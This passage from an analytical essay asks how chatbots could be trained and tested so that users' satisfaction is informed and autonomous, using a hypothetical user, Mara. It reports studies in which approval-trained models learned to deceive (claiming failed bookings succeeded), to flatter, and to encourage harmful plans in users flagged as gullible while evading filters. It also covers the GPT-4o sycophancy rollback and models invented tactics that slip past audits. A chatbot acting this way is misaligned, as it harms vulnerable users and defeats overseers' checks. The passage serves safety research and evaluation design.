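The break causes a different difficulty because it removes the chatbot's company along with its influence, as Mara's four cases show. Suppose her comfort returns to 5 without the chatbot, except in the help case, where her new friends keep it at 6. Suppose also that any new standards survive both the disclosure and the break.

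| Case | Rating after the chatbot | After learning about her friends | After a month's break | Which life she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | Friends throughout |
| False belief | 7.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | Friends throughout |
| Shifted standards | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.4 | Friends at the start, quiet evenings later |
| Comfort | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | Friends throughout |

In the comfort case, her rating falls during the break although nothing was wrong with her judgement. In the shifted-standards case, it falls by 3.2 points because her quiet evenings are less pleasant, even though she still prefers them. A fall during the break therefore does not show that the earlier rating was inauthentic. It is more useful to ask which life she prefers. If she goes back to preferring friends while people who kept the chatbot do not, that suggests her new standard depended on hearing it repeated.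 Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting rose most in the final week, so a break of a few days would mostly measure how much people missed the chatbot.

The table also shows why the first step is necessary. Without a record from before the chatbot, Mara looks the same as someone who has always liked quiet evenings. With that record, even if her new standards persist after both the disclosure and the break, the trial can still show that they changed and whether they changed more than in the other groups.

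Finally, the trial would need many participants or carefully chosen ones. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose the chatbot raises the ratings of 1% of its users by 5 points through false beliefs and doesn't affect the rest. The average rises by only 0.05 points, which is 0.025 standard deviations if ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so the trial would need about 55,000 people per group. If 10% of participants were affected, about 550 per group would be enough.

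Recruiting lonely people who already take their troubles to a chatbot would be the natural way to raise that share, but they are also the people a frank answer from their friends could hurt most. A more cautious trial could leave out the friends and disclose only what the chatbot did. This would test the autonomy condition and most of the easier half of the information condition, which concerns the user's beliefs about the chatbot. It would not test beliefs about other people, such as Mara's about her friends.

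## Whether the conditions can be used in training

A trial of debriefed judgement tests a chatbot that already exists. The results could then be used to train the chatbot to get better at producing satisfaction that is informed and autonomous. But a test that works well on a chatbot nobody trained to pass it may stop working once passing earns a reward. Training on simpler measures of approval has already gone wrong in this way.

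### What training on approval has done

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and estimated how such people would rate each conversation. The researchers mostly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They collected ratings, trained the model to give well-rated replies more often and badly rated ones less often, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

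| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they badly wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about the booking tool's failure | Claim that the booking had gone through, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the harmful choice | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users made it |
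| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The two tricks in the booking setting resemble two of Mara's cases. Telling a customer that a failed booking succeeded gives them a false belief. Asking whether they really want to go to New York in this weather makes them care less about the trip, so that the failure no longer counts against the chatbot.

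In another experiment, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users easy to influence. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans and give everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the notes didn't describe the users as gullible.

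The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) opens with one of these conversations, in which the chatbot tells Pedro, a fictional recovering addict, to take a little methamphetamine to get through his work week. It gave this advice only when its memory included information that Pedro depended on its guidance. Carroll told the newspaper that most users would see only reasonable answers, and that nobody outside the company could detect the harmful conversations.

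Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, but those tests had already mostly failed to detect the behaviour. A developer who relied on them might have concluded that the problem was solved.

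The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers designed them to, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users is enough, which their 2% result supports. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, it became unstable and produced no more harm than before. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn whom to influence, but not that it can learn a six-month campaign like the one that changed Mara's standards.

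Real users have rewarded flattery too. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it can't attribute the problem to the ratings alone.

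Before the launch, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

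In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar case against training on immediate approval and asks developers to consider long-term effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of identity. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps with flattery that wears off. It helps less in Mara's case, because her 7.6, given after her standards shifted, is already a long-term rating. As her example showed, when values change over time, counting more months can give the AI a higher reward for changing her mind than for helping her.

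### Five ways to use Sumner's conditions

If long-term satisfaction isn't enough, a developer might build the information and autonomy conditions into training. There are at least five ways to do this, and they need very different data.

| Design | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward debriefed judgement | Ratings from users weeks later, after they learn the relevant facts | Rewards changes in standards that survive the facts |
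| Pay the reward only if an audit passes | Each user's earlier standards and a review of their conversations | Training favours whatever the audit misses |
| Subtract a penalty for detected distortion | A detector that can score every conversation | A small penalty is worth paying, and a large one makes the chatbot avoid personal subjects |
| Write the conditions as rules | A text, examples, and a way to judge replies by it | Other rewards can outweigh the rules |
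| Use the conditions only for evaluation | A trial with a sample of users | Can miss harm to a few people, and developers can ignore the result |

### Rewarding debriefed judgement

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came close to the first design with a chatbot that advised shoppers. In a typical case, the shopper needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can see which of three televisions has it, but the shopper can't. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the conversation as soon as it ends, which rewards the chatbot for making the televisions sound good.

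Liang and colleagues instead had another model simulate what happened after the shopper's decision and showed the rater that outcome before asking for a rating. The model predicted the outcome without seeing what the chatbot had told the shopper, so the chatbot could still influence what the shopper bought but couldn't make the purchase seem to turn out well. Language models also played the shoppers and raters in this training.

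Liang and colleagues then tested the results on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their needs, and rated the service again. True utility in the table below is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating after | True utility | Regret rate |
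|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would slightly prefer the worse chatbot. The results are good evidence that rewarding informed ratings can reduce deception. However, the researchers told participants what to look for, so the chatbot had no chance to change their standards. The experiment tests something like Sumner's information condition, but not his autonomy condition.

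Friendships are also harder to simulate than purchases. To predict what Mara would learn about her friends, a model would need to know what they think of her, and a chatbot company usually has only Mara's account. If the chatbot has influenced that account, the prediction will repeat the error it was meant to expose. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, long-running situations will need more adaptive simulations.

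Even with perfect information, debriefed judgement would be a flawed reward. After learning the truth, Mara would still rate her life higher if the chatbot had shifted her standards (7.6) than if it had helped her (6.8). Debriefing removes the incentive to deceive her but not the incentive to change what she cares about. The developer could instead score her life by her original weights, under which the shifted-standards case scores 3.4, but the same rule would stop a therapy chatbot from questioning Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought.

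The reward could also teach the chatbot to make Mara care less about the truth before the debriefing. In the false-belief case, her informed rating is 7.6 − 4.8k, where k is how much it matters to her, from 0 to 1, that her friendships are real. Suppose the chatbot's help finds her friends only half the time and otherwise leaves her rating at 2.6, for an average reward of 4.7. The false belief gives a higher reward if k is below about 0.6, so the chatbot could benefit from lowering k even if she still cared somewhat about the truth.

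### Waiting for the outcome

Debriefed ratings would also arrive slowly. If Mara talks to a chatbot every evening for six months and then gives one rating, developers have to work out which of about 180 conversations led to it. Engineers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues think it explains why developers settle for immediate signals, and they describe three ways to do better, from cheapest to most expensive.

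The easiest way to use the conditions in training is to score each reply on whether it encourages habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as living with uncertainty or considering another person's perspective. Anderson and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a possible romance. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks of hearing it the user may be no closer to an honest view of the situation. Scoring single replies could discourage this repeated reassurance. But a chatbot can also learn to only appear to encourage these habits, for instance by asking a user how her friends might see things and then supplying the flattering answer itself.

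A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. Developers can then reward progress as it happens. Let Φ(s) be the predicted outcome at point s in the conversation. When the conversation moves from s to s′, the chatbot receives a bonus:

bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If developers set Φ to zero at the end of every conversation, the bonuses always add up to minus the first prediction, whatever the chatbot does. So they don't change which strategy earns the most overall, but they do help training find good replies sooner. Anderson and colleagues stress that this solves only the timing problem, since someone still has to choose the outcome. If the outcome is Mara's unadjusted rating, the bonuses will lead the chatbot to shift her standards sooner.

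The most expensive way to use the conditions in training is to compare whole series of conversations and prefer those that leave people with less regret or greater clarity. This requires following people over time, and many will stop answering follow-up questions.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) shows how a lack of outcome data can change the training goal. It concerns Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The natural outcome to train on would be the change in users' scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question survey of depression symptoms. But surveys are a burden and many people drop out, so the researchers use a model that predicts whether the user will return. A computer can log return visits automatically.

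They defend this choice by noting that people can't benefit from a therapy chatbot they don't use, and that Ash users who engage more tend to improve more. Returning is therefore a sensible outcome to study. But people may also engage more because they are improving, and a user who has recovered or joined a choir may have no reason to return. Returning can also be a sign of something unhealthy. In the trial by the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, almost a quarter of participants came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more.

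Anderson and colleagues propose that developers start with voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, use them to evaluate chatbots, and train on them only after checking that they work. They want at least one widely available, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing. Users would also pick a role for the chatbot, such as a concierge who does as they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them.

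Anderson and colleagues answer the objection that ordinary preference training suits most users by leaving it as the default. They also expect the objection that long-term outcomes are too noisy or private to collect, and reply that engagement is a poor measure too and that training on it already affects people's lives without anyone checking how. This is a good reason to measure long-term outcomes, but training on a noisy reward could still produce a worse chatbot than training on a simple one, so their plan to evaluate before training is the better answer.

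The objection about paternalism is harder to answer. Anderson and colleagues would let users overrule the chatbot or switch modes at any time, and the chatbot would briefly explain why it disagrees. The choice of mode is also useful evidence about autonomy, because someone who asked for a coach has agreed in advance to a certain kind of influence. But Mara came for company and might never turn the coach on, or, if her standards had already shifted, might turn it off as soon as it mentioned a choir.

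### Paying only if an audit passes

A developer could check how the chatbot brought about Mara's rating instead of asking her for a better one. The chatbot would receive her rating as its reward if an audit found her satisfaction informed and autonomous, and no reward otherwise. The auditor might compare what she says now with what she said she valued in the autumn, and read her conversations for a recurring theme.

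Suppose the audit always passes real help and misses shifted standards with probability m. Shifting Mara's standards then earns 7.6m on average, and helping her earns 6.8. The shift earns more only if

m > 6.8 / 7.6 ≈ 0.89

If help always works, an audit could miss the manipulation most of the time and still make help the better strategy. If help works half the time and earns 4.7 on average, the threshold for the miss rate falls to 4.7 / 7.6, or about 62%. If the audit also wrongly fails help 10% of the time, the thresholds fall to about 81% when help always works and 56% when it works half the time.

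The miss rate also depends on how the chatbot goes about shifting her standards. Here are four invented tactics:

| Tactic | Chance that the audit misses it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stating that friendship is overrated | 5% | 0.4 |
| Praising solitude most evenings | 20% | 1.5 |
| Telling stories about contented hermits | 45% | 3.4 |
| Changing the subject whenever she mentions going out | 90% | 6.8 |

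The audit misses these tactics 40% of the time on average, well below either threshold. But training doesn't use the tactics equally often, because it strengthens whichever earns the most reward. Changing the subject earns slightly more than help that always works (6.84 against 6.80) and much more than help that works half the time. So the developer needs to know the audit's highest miss rate, which a test of typical cases can't measure.

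Williams and colleagues trained a model to make bookings, and it behaved much like this. In the closest thing to a real test of an audit, they used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove training conversations it judged harmful. The booking model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the researchers think is harder to detect.

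In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that got through. Discarding a conversation is milder than giving it zero reward, because the model learns nothing from a discarded conversation. A stricter audit that gave zero reward might therefore do better than the filter, but it would still have to recognise the borderline cases, which the filter failed to do.

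The best defense of audits is that they don't have to be perfect. Without an audit, all four tactics in the table would earn 7.6, more than help earns. An audit makes three of them earn less than even unreliable help. The fourth, changing the subject, may also be weaker than assumed. If it only moved Mara's weights to 0.5 each, she would rate her life 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and the tactic would earn 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95. That is more than help earns if it works half the time, but less than reliable help earns. A developer could therefore reduce the incentive to use these tactics both by improving the audit and by making the chatbot better at helping.

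Training also can't strengthen a tactic that the chatbot never tries. But Williams and colleagues' models behaved well almost all the time at first, and random variation still produced harmful replies, which training then reinforced.

In a trial, researchers can compare a group that used the chatbot with a group that didn't, and find that more of the first group stopped caring about friends. They can't tell from this whether Mara herself would have changed anyway. They don't need to know that for the trial, but an audit that decides the reward for Mara's conversations has to establish it.

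### Subtracting a penalty

An audit that gives zero reward for detected manipulation can't penalize it any further. The developer could instead subtract λ points from the reward whenever a detector finds distortion. Shifting Mara's standards then earns 7.6 − λ(1 − m) on average, where m is the probability that the detector misses the shift. With λ = 7.6, this is the same as the audit. With λ = 20, the shift earns more than unreliable help only if the detector misses it more than about 86% of the time, compared with 62% under the audit.

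A very large penalty can backfire because detectors raise false alarms. Helping Mara might trigger one, since help changes her beliefs too. If the detector wrongly flags such help with probability f and the penalty is 20, unreliable help has an expected reward of 4.7 − 20f. Merely keeping her company has a reward of 3.4 and probably raises few alarms, so it has the higher reward once f is above 6.5%. A heavy penalty could therefore produce a pleasant chatbot that never suggests anything, and the detector would not flag this as a problem.

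Williams and colleagues also tried a version of this design, using the flagged conversations as examples of what to avoid. This sometimes helped, but none of their filtering methods was clearly the best. When they combined this method with a stricter filter that scored harm from 1 to 5, the benefits were not additive.

### Writing the conditions as rules

A developer can also describe the behaviour it wants and train the model to follow that description. This needs no data about Mara, and it can address the chatbot's influence directly, without waiting to see whether her satisfaction is authentic.

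Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character the company wants its chatbot to have. Anthropic wants Claude to consider people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and to avoid flattering them or encouraging them to rely on it when this does them no real good. It accepts the kinds of reliance that people "would endorse on reflection". Relying on Claude for code is fine if a user doesn't want to learn to write it, but may not be if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

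The constitution also covers a case like Mara's. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled.

Endorsement on reflection is close to Christman's later test of autonomy and has the same weakness, since Mara would be reflecting with standards the chatbot had encouraged. The constitution has some protection against this because it also mentions people's genuine interests and describes flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive. These ideas don't depend on Mara's approval. They bring in some of the objective standards that Sumner wanted to avoid, and the chatbot has to judge how they apply.

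OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company commits to training for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Because this covers what OpenAI rewards as well as what a model should do, it addresses the problem closer to its source than a rule about replies does. But the company still needs some way to tell beneficial time from the other kind, and asking users may not be enough, since Mara enjoys her evenings and would say they benefit her.

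The Model Spec gives a model less freedom to judge what is good for people. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, and wants its models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users within set limits. Some defaults, including truthfulness, should change only if someone explicitly asks. If Mara told such a chatbot to stop mentioning choirs, it would presumably comply. That respects her decision, but if her standards changed, her instructions to the chatbot would soon change too.

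Both companies admit that their models may not behave as described. When Anthropic announced the constitution in January 2026, it wrote that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude might not always live up to it. OpenAI says that training sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

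The GPT-4o update is an example of a reward overriding written rules. The Decoder reported that the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec already called for models to act as "a firm sounding board" for people's ideas instead of handing out praise. OpenAI released its sycophantic update two months later. The rules were clear enough, but the company had added a reward that encouraged the opposite behavior, and it had no test at launch to show which was having more effect.

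A model can also appeal to a rule while breaking it. When Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy models write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, even when the researchers made that very hard to argue. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, but a developer who asks a model whether it is respecting people's long-term interests still shouldn't be reassured just because it gives a convincing yes.

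### Keeping the test out of training

The last option is to leave the conditions out of the reward. The developer trains the chatbot in some other way, runs a trial like the one with debriefed judgements, and doesn't release the chatbot if it fails. Because the test never affects the reward, training doesn't teach the chatbot to exploit gaps in the test. The evidence can also be slower and more expensive to collect, since a trial might need only a few thousand people, while training would need ratings from far more.

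The choice of test matters, because public tests of sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect what Williams and colleagues' models had learned. They recommend reading flagged conversations from users like those in the model's training, which only the developer can do. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block one, even when users like the new version. Anderson and colleagues propose rerunning the same tests after each major update and publishing what each mode is meant to increase.

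Random sampling can miss harm to a small group. Suppose a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, and a reviewer who reads a manipulated user's conversations recognises the manipulation 30% of the time. If reviewers read the conversations of 100 random users, they have only a 45% chance of catching any case. If they instead read those of 100 lonely or dependent users, and the chatbot manipulates 20% of this group, the chance rises above 99%. Finding these users means looking for the same signs of vulnerability that a manipulative chatbot would use, so the developer should not use its labels for vulnerable users in training.

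Evaluation also creates some of this pressure, because developers choose between versions. Suppose one version in five is manipulative, and the trial always passes an honest version but misses a manipulative one 30% of the time. If a developer releases a random version that passes, even this imperfect trial cuts the chance of releasing a manipulative one from 20% to about 7%.

Suppose the developer tests ten versions and releases whichever passes with the highest user satisfaction. In Mara's example, manipulation produces higher ratings than help, so a manipulative version will win whenever at least one passes. The chance of that is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. The trial still helps, since without it the developer would pick a manipulative version 89% of the time. But using satisfaction to make the final choice removes most of the trial's protection. It would be safer to choose among the passing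 versions by something harder to raise through conversation, such as how many people who said they wanted friends had joined a club or seen someone that week.
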